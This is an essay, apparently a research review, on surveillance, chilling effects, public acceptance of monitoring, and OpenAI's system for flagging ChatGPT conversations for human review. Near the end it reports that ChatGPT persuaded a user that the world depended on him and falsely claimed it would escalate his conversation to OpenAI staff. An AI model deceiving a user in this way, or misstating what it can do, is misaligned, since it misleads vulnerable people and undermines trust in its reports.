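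A survey of 377 ride-hailing drivers in China gives more reason for concern. In *Does algorithmic control facilitate platform workers' deviant behavior toward customers?*, Wang, Wang and Li (2024) found that tighter algorithmic control was associated with more misconduct towards customers. They argue that constant control wears down drivers' self-control. The link between control and this exhaustion was weaker where the algorithm was more transparent. Transparency had a different benefit in Paderborn, where known rules let people calculate risks. But the survey data were self-reported, and drivers who were already having trouble with customers may have felt more tightly controlled. The survey also had no comparison group under human supervisors.

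### From one report to a tax return or a job

The Paderborn students each made one report about a random number to people they need never meet again. An employee has to face the same manager the next day and may lose a promotion or a job over a lie, so shame and material risk are likely to be greater at work. In the experiment, even liars who were caught left with more money than they had when they arrived. A program also has little to misread in a card, or in the sliders in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's task, whereas a tax deduction or a long break can need explaining.

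Students may also react to hidden rules more strongly than other people. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) ran a tax experiment with 200 students and 320 taxpayers. The students complied less than the taxpayers and responded most when they did not know the chance of an audit. The taxpayers mostly did not react to changes in the audit odds or the fine. Hiding a program's rules might therefore produce far fewer extreme lies among ordinary taxpayers than it did in Paderborn.

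The experiment also held constant how many reports get checked, which is what automation most easily changes. A tax office with enough staff to audit a few returns in a hundred could have software compare every return with records from banks and employers. With the experiment's prizes, a full lie and an honest report are worth the same on average when the chance of a penalty is 80%, since 0.2 × €90 + 0.8 × €15 = €30. Smaller lies stop paying at lower chances. If software caught and penalized more than 80% of lies, no lie would pay on average, and an increase that large could easily make up for the lost shame, provided people knew about it.

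## Chilling effects on lawful speech and searching

Software that checks every record can deter dishonesty, but it also records what honest employees do. If a call-centre agent stops padding her complaint log because the company now audits it, the monitoring has deterred her. The same monitoring has a chilling effect if she also stops messaging a colleague about joining a union because she thinks somebody may read the message. A company that counts only padded logs will not notice the chilling effect.

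### What a study has to show

To establish a chilling effect, a study needs evidence of three things:

1. People became more aware that someone or something might be monitoring them.
2. They then did less of something lawful and harmless.
3. A comparison with other topics, people or places rules out other causes of the fall.

The comparison is the hardest part, because the effect consists of things people did not say or read. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who set out an early version of the theory in 1978 and admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Asking people whether surveillance silenced them is easier, but anyone who wants to challenge a surveillance programme has a reason to say it did. American courts have been wary of such claims. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a "subjective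 'chill'" was not enough to bring a case, and in February 2013 it relied on that ruling to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance.

Four months later, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked. The documents described NSA programmes such as PRISM, which gathered data from large internet companies. The programmes were already running, so the main change in June 2013 was how much the public knew. This gave researchers a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for many people and that researchers did not arrange.

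### Wikipedia before and after June 2013

Penney selected 48 English-language Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. All the articles are legal to read. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell by 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

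Two averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures)

Here b₁ is the trend before June 2013, b₂ is the sudden change, and b₃ is the change in trend.

The article on Hamas distorted the results. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Views of the other 47 articles fell by 24% immediately after the disclosures. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but then began falling by about 26,000 a month. With the Hamas article included, the drop was larger but the change in trend was no longer detectable, so the evidence for a lasting chill depends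 on leaving it out. Excluding it is reasonable because war explains both peaks. But the second peak suggests that many people will read about a sensitive topic despite the disclosures if they have a strong enough reason.

Penney then compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive with articles unlikely to worry anyone:

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
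|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No clear change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Continued to grow |

Much of the 26% was therefore not specific to terrorism. Penney subtracts the fall across Wikipedia, which leaves 11 percentage points. Subtracting the fall in the security articles instead leaves only seven. Penney calls the fall in the security articles statistically insignificant, but by his own figures a change that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. His stronger evidence is a further analysis that accounts for how each month's traffic tends to resemble the last. In that analysis, traffic to the terrorism articles still fell by 25%, and traffic to the security articles showed no detectable change.

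Other events could also have affected traffic to the terrorism articles. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to some of them, and part of the drop may be that interest fading. The long decline is also odd, because one would expect a reaction to news to be strongest at first and then wear off, though newspapers kept publishing Snowden's documents for months.

Penney acknowledges that his data count page views rather than people, and do not show which country readers were in or whether they read about the topic elsewhere. His study is good evidence that views of sensitive articles fell more than views of others, and weaker evidence that fear of surveillance was the reason.

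If fear was the reason, it probably wasn't fear of prosecution. Penney had 415 online workers rate the topics from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a topic, but 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Penney argues that people also worry about embarrassment, misuse of their data, or officials labelling them as deviant.

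### Google searches

Penney modelled his study on *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, a paper by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, describes an analysis of 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters scored each term's sensitivity, and popular search terms served as a comparison. People searched less for terms they believed might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney reports a 5% fall, while one version of the paper gives roughly 10% for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble.

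StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a press report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Tucker's reply, in effect, was that any change was surprising. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a note published by Wittes (2014), she wrote that there were many reasons to expect none, including that the revelations might interest few people. An average fall of 5% could also mean that one person in twenty gave up such searches entirely, which would be a serious loss for those people.

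Another objection is that people may have taken their searches elsewhere, a caveat Silicon Republic attributes to the researchers themselves. Someone who switches to a more private search engine is still searching, so a fall in Google searches can overstate how much searching people gave up.

The pattern across countries is also hard to explain. According to Priceonomics, people outside the United States cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. Foreigners may have worried more about what the NSA could do with embarrassing facts, or something unrelated may have changed. StatsChat says searches of interest to the government fell only in the United States, whereas the abstract reports a fall across countries.

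The two natural experiments also differ on how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says the fall on Google was over within a few months. Both studies used the same government list and the same event, so their findings are not fully independent. Any other event in mid-2013 that reduced interest in terrorism would have affected both.

Penney's later survey of internet users, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), compared reactions to four hypothetical threats. In Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), he reports that many respondents said government surveillance would make them less likely to write about certain things and more careful about what they searched for. Respondents expected a comparable effect from a law against some kinds of online speech. Unlike the events of June 2013,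 a survey like this can separate the effects of different threats, but it measures what people expect to do rather than what they do.

### What factory workers hid

Monitored people can also hide what they do instead of stopping. For his 2012 study *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein placed students as ordinary workers in a Chinese mobile phone factory whose open floor let managers see every production line. The students found that their colleagues had worked out better ways of doing the job but switched to the official method when managers came near, because explaining a departure from procedure was more trouble than it was worth.

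Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines, so that workers could see one another but managers could not easily see them. Output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15%. The workers could now share and improve their methods openly among themselves. The curtains may also have helped in other ways, such as reducing distractions.

The factory's loss closely resembles that from a chilling effect, because the hidden methods harmed nobody and the company would have wanted them. One could also call it deterrence, since the methods broke the factory's rules. The loss came from human monitoring, and the managers could not see it. A study of software monitoring would also need an observer among the workers, because a log of official steps looks the same whether workers have no better method or are hiding one.

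### What happens when surveillance improves

Neither Wikipedia nor Google data can show what would happen if monitoring became twice as effective. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, approach that question with a mathematical model of an authority, such as a government or an employer, and the people under it. Each person chooses how much dissent to express, and six quantities matter:

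| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Desired dissent, δ | How much a person would express if free to, from 0 to 1 |
| Expressed dissent, a | How much the person does express, from 0 up to δ |
| Boldness, β | How much the person values expression compared with avoiding punishment |
| Tolerance, τ | The most dissent that the authority leaves unpunished |
| Severity, ψ | How harsh the punishment is |
| Surveillance, ν | How capable the monitoring is, from 0 to 1 |

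The authority notices dissent of loudness a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so louder dissent is easier to notice unless surveillance is perfect (ν = 1). People choose a to maximize β(1 − δ + a) minus the punishment they expect.

Suppose an employee has a boldness of 2 and a desired dissent of 0.5, tolerance is 0.2, and every offence carries the same punishment of 1. If she limits her dissent to 0.2, she loses 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. If she speaks freely, her expected punishment equals her chance of being noticed. When surveillance is 0.1, that chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is less than 0.6, so she speaks freely. When surveillance rises to 0.5, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she limits her dissent to 0.2 even though the punishment is the same.

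Daymude and colleagues conclude that self-censorship generally increases with surveillance. Their formulas contain an exception, however, when the punishment grows with the offence. With the same tolerance and a severity of 1, they give the following limits on how much dissent a person will express:

| Surveillance | Boldness 0.8 | Boldness 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
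| 0.8 | 0.20 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.20 | No limit |

As surveillance improves, timid people limit themselves to what the authority tolerates, while bold people speak more freely. Under weak surveillance, toning down a complaint makes the authority less likely to notice it. When the authority notices everything, toning it down only reduces the penalty, and a bold enough person does not think the reduction is worth holding back for. Better surveillance could therefore leave an organization hearing only from its most determined critics.

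The model also helps explain why an absence of punishment is poor evidence that people feel free. In the model, the authority's best policy is to tolerate nothing, observe everything, and threaten punishment so severe that everyone complies and it never has to punish anybody.

Daymude and colleagues cite the fall in Wikipedia traffic as an example of what they predict, but it fits their model only loosely. In the model, people hold back only what they think the authority would punish, whereas Penney's raters mostly did not expect trouble for reading an encyclopedia. The model leaves out the discomfort of being recorded. It also does not distinguish between observation by a program and observation by a person. Software can raise ν cheaply by covering everyone, but if people dread a human reader more, the model can represent that only as greater severity.

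### Whether software chills more than a person

There are good reasons to expect automated monitoring to have a larger chilling effect than human monitoring. It can cover everyone all the time, and few people know what it looks for. The terrorism keywords in Penney's source included "recruitment", "pirates" and "Nigeria", which hardly anyone would guess. A person who can't tell which words will trigger a flag may avoid the whole subject, whereas an employee can more easily learn what annoys a particular supervisor and avoid only that. In Paderborn, hidden rules seem to have encouraged people to tell larger lies to a machine, but people with nothing to gain from a risk may respond to the same uncertainty by being more careful.

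There are also good reasons to expect a smaller chilling effect. Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), describe a driver who panics at the sight of a parked police car but hardly cares about mass digital surveillance. The police car suggests that someone is interested in that driver in particular, which mass surveillance does not. Human monitoring is also expensive, and they note that even East Germany kept files on only a little over a third of its people.

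People learned from the 2013 disclosures both that computers were collecting their data and that officials could search it, so their reactions don't show whether automated or human monitoring deterred them. A reader who then avoided the article on car bombs may have feared a program, an analyst, or a program that would alert an analyst.

None of these studies directly tested whether people give up more lawful but sensitive searches or messages when told that a person will read them than when told that only software will process them. The closest experiments suggest different effects. Schlund and Zitek's students offered fewer ideas when they appeared to be monitored by software than when monitored by a human assistant, but people who thought they were talking to a computer seemed more willing to disclose personal matters. Neither experiment involved politics or a record that could later be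 used against anyone.

### Cameras, hand cleaning and emergency care

Hospitals have produced more evidence on how people react to observers and devices, though most of it concerns rules that staff are supposed to follow. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants changed their behaviour because of a camera (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%). They contrast this with 42.2% for people who knew a human observer was present.

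The contrast is weaker than it looks. The 15% is self-reported, while the 42.2% comes from objective measures such as hand cleaning, and nobody has pooled the studies behind it. Herath and colleagues urge caution for that reason. Only about half of participants noticed the camera, and a person in the room is harder to miss. Researchers also usually watch the footage later, so camera studies often involve delayed human monitoring.

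Sensors come closer to automated monitoring. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) describes an intensive care unit in Germany where dispensers recorded every use of hand sanitizer. On ten mornings, a student also stood in some of the rooms and openly noted whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff used the dispensers 2.56 times per patient on those mornings and 1.37 times on other days. Use returned to its earlier level as soon as the student left.

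A study in São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, found that staff cleaned their hands on 40.3% of occasions when only an electronic system was recording. Human observers had recorded 56.3% and 64.7% in two earlier phases. The electronic system recorded 70.6% in the second of those phases, so more generous counting by the observers does not by itself explain the gap. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites two earlier studies in which hand cleaning was 2.6 and 3 times as high under human observation as under electronic recording alone.

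These results suggest that a person in the room affects behaviour much more than a silent sensor does. But the German dispensers did not identify who had used them, so staff had little to fear from the data, whereas a search history is attached to a name and can last for years. Being observed also made staff do more of what the hospital wanted, which is quite different from making people keep quiet. The effect on staff ended when the observer left, but someone who worries about a permanent record has no such moment when it becomes safe to speak.

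Some hospitals now record the resuscitation of children so that AI can document procedures and assess the team. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) accept, citing Herath and colleagues, that cameras change behaviour less often than direct observers do. But they still worry that clinicians will show less emotion, avoid unusual but appropriate decisions, and favour actions that look good in the record. An AI trained on such recordings would then learn this altered behaviour.

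Their paper argues a position and reports no new data, so it does not show that AI recording has these effects. It cites interviews in which staff said that video review of trauma care shaped their decisions and constrained how they expressed emotion. It also cites a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording consultations, often for fear of lawsuits. In both cases, they were reacting to the people who might later watch the footage. A doctor who expects a lawyer to see it has the same reason for caution whether software or a colleague analyses it first.

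De Masi and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians control the footage by default, and that hospitals get separate consent before using it to measure performance or train AI. They also want evaluations to compare how teams communicate with and without recording. An evaluation that also varied who would see the footage could test whether clinicians hold back because of the camera, the software or the people watching.

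## How country, setting and safeguards change acceptance

De Masi and colleagues would let hospitals keep using cameras and AI, but they want clinicians to control the footage. Safeguards like this can change how people react to monitoring, even when the same person or system does it. Reactions also depend on the country and on what the monitoring is meant to detect.

### Traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States

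Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, described three ways of monitoring roads to people in three regions:

- In conventional monitoring, human operators watch the camera feeds and notify others when they see an accident.
- In AI-enhanced monitoring, software analyses the footage, recognizes accidents and violations, and identifies vehicles and pedestrians. Officers then act on what it reports.
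- AI-enhanced monitoring with public shaming adds facial recognition and shows violators' faces, names and IDs on roadside screens. China has used such screens against jaywalkers.

The survey therefore compares human monitoring with something close to flag and review, since officers act in the AI-enhanced version too.

Each participant saw all three descriptions, in varying order, and answered sixteen questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. Four questions covered capability, such as whether the system would reduce accidents, and four covered risks such as data breaches and errors. Another four covered whether participants would know the system's purpose and who was responsible for it. The last four measured acceptance, such as whether participants thought such systems should be illegal. The researchers received 720 responses and analysed 601, about 200 from each region. They excluded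 responses that were unfinished, came from other regions or took less than two and a half minutes.

| Average rating | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Acceptance: AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Acceptance: AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Perceived risk: conventional | 4.21 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Perceived risk: AI-enhanced | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
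| Perceived risk: AI with public shaming | 4.46 | 5.44 | 5.37 |

People in China, Europe and the United States accepted conventional cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by 0.93 points in Europe and 1.12 in the United States, but made no detectable difference in China. The paper's abstract describes conventional monitoring as the most preferred in all regions, but its figures for China don't support this. Chinese participants accepted AI monitoring with public shaming less than ordinary AI monitoring, but more than Europeans or Americans accepted AI monitoring without shaming.

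Europeans and Americans also thought the AI would be less capable than human operators, so they were not reluctantly giving up safety to protect their privacy. Europeans rated the AI's capability at 4.18, compared with 4.49 for human operators, and Americans rated it at 4.08, compared with 4.58.

Acceptance of conventional cameras was nearly identical across countries, which makes it less likely that Chinese participants just rate everything higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may be more used to AI in daily life, from payments to policing, or may value collective benefits more, but the survey measured neither. Some participants may also have hesitated to criticize a system that resembles their government's policy.

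The descriptions also differed in what was monitored. The human operators only looked for accidents, while the AI also caught violations and identified people. Someone who objects to being identified at every crossing would rate the AI version lower for that reason, and might object just as much if people did the identifying. Part of the drop in Europe and the United States could therefore be a reaction to wider enforcement. Participants also saw the options side by side, which may have enlarged the differences, as may have happened in Raveendhran and Fast's first two experiments.

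The researchers recruited participants through online platforms and snowball sampling, in which participants pass a survey on to people they know. Such a sample is enough to show that the same descriptions drew very different reactions from these three groups, but not to estimate what share of Chinese citizens accept AI traffic cameras. The researchers also assigned people to the region where they had lived longest in the past decade, so a Chinese student now in Sweden could count as Chinese. They did not record education, so if one group was more educated than the others, some of the apparent effect of region could be an effect of schooling.

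### Scanning phones for evidence of crime

In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check users' photos against a database of known child sexual abuse images. Checking files on the user's own device is called client-side scanning. Security researchers objected strongly to extending scans from shared files to private devices, and Apple shelved the plan.

*Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the German public shared this objection. The 1,062 participants roughly matched the population in age, gender and region. Each read six scenarios in which pre-installed software searched their data and either the police or a private company investigated anything suspicious. The scenarios also differed in what the software searched (images or text messages) and where (on a device or in cloud storage).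 For each scenario, participants said whether they would approve of the scan to fight each of five crimes.

| Crime | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% |
| Terrorism | 61.2% |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% |
| Drug use | 33.3% |

The scan was the same for every crime, so the differences in approval show how much acceptance depends on the crime it targets. About twice as many people approved of it for child abuse (65.2%) as for drug use (33.3%), which makes the odds of approval about 3.8 times as high. The paper's statistical model gives a larger odds ratio of 11.57, mainly because it estimates how much the crime changes a given person's answers, while the percentages average over people with very different attitudes.

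No other feature of the scan mattered nearly as much. Participants were more willing to accept an investigation by the police than by a company (an odds ratio of 1.87). Whether the software searched a device or the cloud made almost no difference (1.06), although this point had most alarmed security researchers. Participants may have cared little about the distinction because the scenarios did not mention that people can avoid a cloud scan by turning off cloud storage, whereas a scan built into the phone is harder to avoid.

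Only 80 participants approved of every scan, and 114 disapproved of every scan. The other 82% answered differently depending on the circumstances, so a single figure for "support for scanning" would misrepresent most of them. Of the 848 people who approved of at least one scan, 54.6% worried about misuse, 18% did not, and the rest were undecided.

Acceptance also varied within Germany. Geierhaas and colleagues had expected more wariness in the east because of its history of political repression. In their model, adjusted for age, gender, income and education, people in the west had about 2.4 times the odds of approving. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 4.5, and other differences between east and west could contribute to the gap. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with national averages, including the American and Chinese ones in the traffic survey.

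In their summary of the study, Geierhaas and colleagues warn that majority support is no "carte blanche for surveillance", and that lower support for scanning for lesser crimes underlines the risk of feature creep. A government could win approval for a scanner by promising to look for child abuse and later use it to look for tax evasion, a use most participants did not support.

### Later surveys and the wording of the question

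In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call "chat control", that would require online services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The European Commission (2023) then surveyed more than 26,000 people about its own proposal, and 78% supported it, according to COFACE (2023), a network of family organizations. Eurochild, which campaigns for children's rights, cites the same survey as finding that, where there was a significant risk of abuse, 87% supported detection in emails and chats and 83% supported it in end-to-end encrypted messages.

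Patrick Breyer, a leading opponent of the proposal, objects in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control* that the poll's wording implied software could find abuse without ever flagging innocent messages. He cites another survey in which 72% rejected having their own messages searched without suspicion, after learning of a high risk of false positives.

These polls differ too much to isolate the effect of false positives. The survey Breyer cites asked about people's own messages and, as he describes it, about "suspicious material" in general, while the Commission's asked about child abuse. Given how much the crime mattered in Germany, that difference alone could explain much of the gap.

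Geierhaas and colleagues isolated the effect of background information. Before the scenarios, one group read critics' warnings about mass surveillance, expanding use and innocent people falling under suspicion. A second group read that scanning could solve or prevent serious crimes, and a third read neither argument. Approval was 48%, 50% and 51%, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Beyond Buzzwords*, which draws on a survey in four Nordic countries, reports that support for scanning fell when the questions stated how it would weaken security. The center opposes requirements that weaken encryption, and its summary gives no figure for the fall. If both results are right, people may discount a general warning but change their answers when a question makes them choose between two things they value.

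The most recent EU-wide evidence comes from a November 2025 survey by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). *People in the EU value encryption and express concern about unauthorised access* reports that most respondents considered encryption important for protecting their private communications. Many worried that criminals, foreign governments, businesses or the police might gain access without their consent. This doesn't show that support for scanning has fallen since 2023, because someone can value encryption and still want an exception for child abuse.

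Independent research on the proposal remains scarce. In November 2025, *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German paper on access to encrypted communications, reported no known studies of whether people accept chat control specifically. Much of the polling comes from the law's sponsor or from groups campaigning for or against it. But Geierhaas and colleagues note that the child-protection group ECPAT found 65% support among Germans for scanning social media in 2021, almost the same as the 65.2% support they found for measures against child abuse. Majority support for that one purpose is therefore probably not just a result of campaigners' questions.

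### What union contracts require

A pedestrian or phone owner who dislikes monitoring can do little about it alone. Workers in a union can bargain over it together, and Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) gives the first broad picture of what they have obtained in the United States. In January and February 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 union members whether their contracts contained any of six terms on automated management and surveillance. These would require the employer to:

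- notify workers before introducing monitoring
- explain how it will use the data
- limit what it collects
- give workers access to the data
- let them correct the data
- let them dispute decisions based on it

Among members, 38% said that their contract had at least one of these terms. Notice was the most common, reported by 23%, while 18% reported a right to an explanation and 12% a right to correct data. Only about 20% said that their contract had none of these terms, and 42% did not know. Equitable Growth combines these two groups when it describes a majority of members as lacking these protections.

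The survey asked members whether they understood how tracking tools affected their job and whether they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. It did not ask whether they accepted being monitored. About half (49%) said they understood, but 38% said they had meaningful input and 34% said they did not. Roughly a quarter of members understood the tools but had no say over them.

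On five-point scales, members reported 0.15 points more understanding and 0.21 points more input for each additional term in their contracts, after Equitable Growth adjusted for demographics, sector and union. The terms may not have caused the difference, since members who take an interest in their contract are more likely both to know its terms and to feel that they have influence.

Notice, explanations, access to data and the right to correct it were each associated with a stronger sense of influence among workers, but limits on data collection were not. Limits may protect workers better than notice does, but workers may never notice that their employer is collecting less data. Judging safeguards by how much influence workers feel could therefore undervalue the one that reduces monitoring most.

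Some evidence suggests that bargaining power helps unions win terms on monitoring. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have such terms, as were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. Again, these unions may just have been better at telling members what they had won. The terms are also poorly matched to where monitoring occurs. Retail workers, for example, report above-average monitoring, but retail unions were among the least likely to have such terms.

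### Who benefits, who can refuse and who knows

Suppose the call centre installs software that scores the tone of every call. An agent's reaction may depend on whether the scores help her or only her employer, whether she can decline, and whether anyone told her about the software. These factors can vary independently. The company could tell everyone about the software but let nobody decline, or run it secretly to find out which agents need more staff on their shift. The surveys do not vary the three factors separately, but they give some evidence on each.

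Many Americans doubt that workers will be the main beneficiaries of AI at work. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people in the labour force. It found that 51% thought only or mostly owners and executives would gain from widespread use of AI at work, while 27% thought workers would gain equally and 6% thought workers would gain most. Two-thirds expected AI to make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and raising pressure to be productive. Employed respondents were less pessimistic about their own jobs, with 34% expecting AI to improve them and 24% expecting it to make them worse without replacing them. Ipsos did not ask about monitoring, but people who expect executives to get most of the benefit have little reason to accept surveillance that executives describe as helpful.

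Most workers do not say yes to monitoring even when it is voluntary and promises to help them. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring employees' experience, asked workers whether they would voluntarily share work emails and instant messages to help their company find and fix problems with that experience. Only 43% said they probably or definitely would, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2024) report in Fortune described workers as comfortable with monitoring. The others may have doubted that the company would use the messages only to help them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers*, majorities expected that employers would misuse the information they collected and that workers would feel inappropriately watched.

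In May 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, released a poll by David Binder Research in which 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that only 7% of respondents who were working said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor work, while 70% said it had not.

The 70% includes people whose employers don't use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose, which means it is not the share of workers under secret monitoring. The poll had 1,588 respondents, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*, and the federation was promoting a disclosure rule when it released the results. The 94% is still believable, because respondents give up nothing by supporting a right to know and few people would turn it down.

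The American Job Quality Survey of early 2025, which Equitable Growth describes, provides better evidence that some workers don't know whether they are monitored. It covered more than 18,000 adults, and 17% of employees were not sure whether their employer used technology to monitor their performance.

Employers often provide disclosure and the ability to refuse in the same document, so the two are easy to confuse. A notice lets an agent adjust her behaviour, look for another job or ask her union to object. But if she has no union and no other offer, the notice only tells her about monitoring she can't change. The quarter of union members who understood the tools but had no input were in much the same position.

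### Why acceptance without a choice is weak evidence of consent

Suppose 100 call-centre agents are asked to sign a form agreeing to tone scoring, and half of them are willing to have their calls scored. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the consequences of refusing affect how well a signature indicates willingness.

| | Refusing costs nothing | Refusing costs the job |
|---|---|---|
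| Willing agents who sign | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Unwilling agents who sign | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Total signatures | 50 | 90 |
| Share of signers who are willing | 90% | 56% |

When refusing means losing the job, the company collects far more signatures but learns much less from each one. Before seeing a form, it could assume a 50% chance that an agent was willing. A signature raises that to only 56%, because nearly everyone signs whether or not they are willing. A refusal would be much more informative, but few people can risk losing the job. Staying in a monitored job is equally weak evidence of willingness when a worker can't afford to leave.

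Anonymous surveys avoid part of this problem, since nobody loses a job for expressing disapproval in one. But people who can't avoid something have a reason to learn to accept it. The high Chinese ratings of AI traffic cameras could reflect approval, familiarity or resignation, and a seven-point scale doesn't distinguish between them. The same is true of the conventional cameras that Europeans and Americans accepted. Researchers could learn more by offering people a real alternative, such as a route without cameras or a phone without the scanner, and counting how many choose it at different prices.

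People can also accept monitoring because of a mistaken belief about it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of online age checks, points out that surveys may not distinguish appropriate acceptance from inappropriate acceptance. A person who approves of message scanning because she wrongly believes the software never flags innocent messages has not agreed to the scanning that would take place.

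Collective agreement gives workers a way to refuse monitoring that most of them lack individually. If a union could have gone on strike over tone scoring but accepted it in exchange for a right to dispute the scores, its acceptance is better evidence of consent than a form each agent had to sign. It is weaker evidence that any one member consents, particularly when 42% of members do not know what their contract says about monitoring.

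Majority support for scanning doesn't amount to consent, because the people who object would have their messages scanned too. Even a willing user can't consent for everyone affected, because the software will also scan what her friends wrote to her.

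## Automated flagging with human review in chatbot services

OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence and other misuse, and its staff read some of what the software flags. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*), and for nearly all of them this monitoring is automated.

Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether a person is reading their conversation. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI".

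### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what happens to a conversation that may involve violence. For example, a user might complain to ChatGPT one evening about the manager who dismissed him, ask the next evening how long people go to prison for stabbing someone, and ask on the third when offices in the district usually close. He may be planning an attack or writing a crime novel.

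The first step is automated detection. Classifiers sort text into categories such as threats, blocklists catch listed terms, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which can process more of a conversation. None of the three messages is alarming alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern within or across conversations. Software has to analyse much more of what a person has written to detect such a pattern.

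Software can also miss a whole class of problem because nobody has set it up to detect it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for users in distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

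If the software flags the user, a trained member of staff reviews the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it includes this step because software may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance", the worry about decontextualization that Schlund and Zitek described. A reviewer who finds three draft chapters in the same conversation can clear the flag, but will already have read the chapters and whatever else the user wrote about his dismissal.

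Reviewers can also ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small number of conversations. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date. This flexibility helps OpenAI respond to people who keep part of a plan to themselves, but it leaves more to the investigators' judgement, so two investigators could reach different decisions about the same conversation.

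| Step | Who sees the conversation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software only | It flags a novelist or misses an attacker |
| Assessment | A trained reviewer | The reviewer takes a plan for fiction, or fiction for a plan |
| Deeper investigation | Investigators, sometimes with expert advice | They misjudge the risk or finish too late |
| Ban | Nobody new, unless the user appeals | An innocent user loses the account, or a dangerous one moves to another service |
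| Referral | Police, and any agency they pass it to | Police act against a harmless person, or receive too little to act on |

Banning a user who poses a real threat is an odd response, because it stops the person from using ChatGPT to plan an attack but also ends the conversation in which OpenAI noticed the danger.

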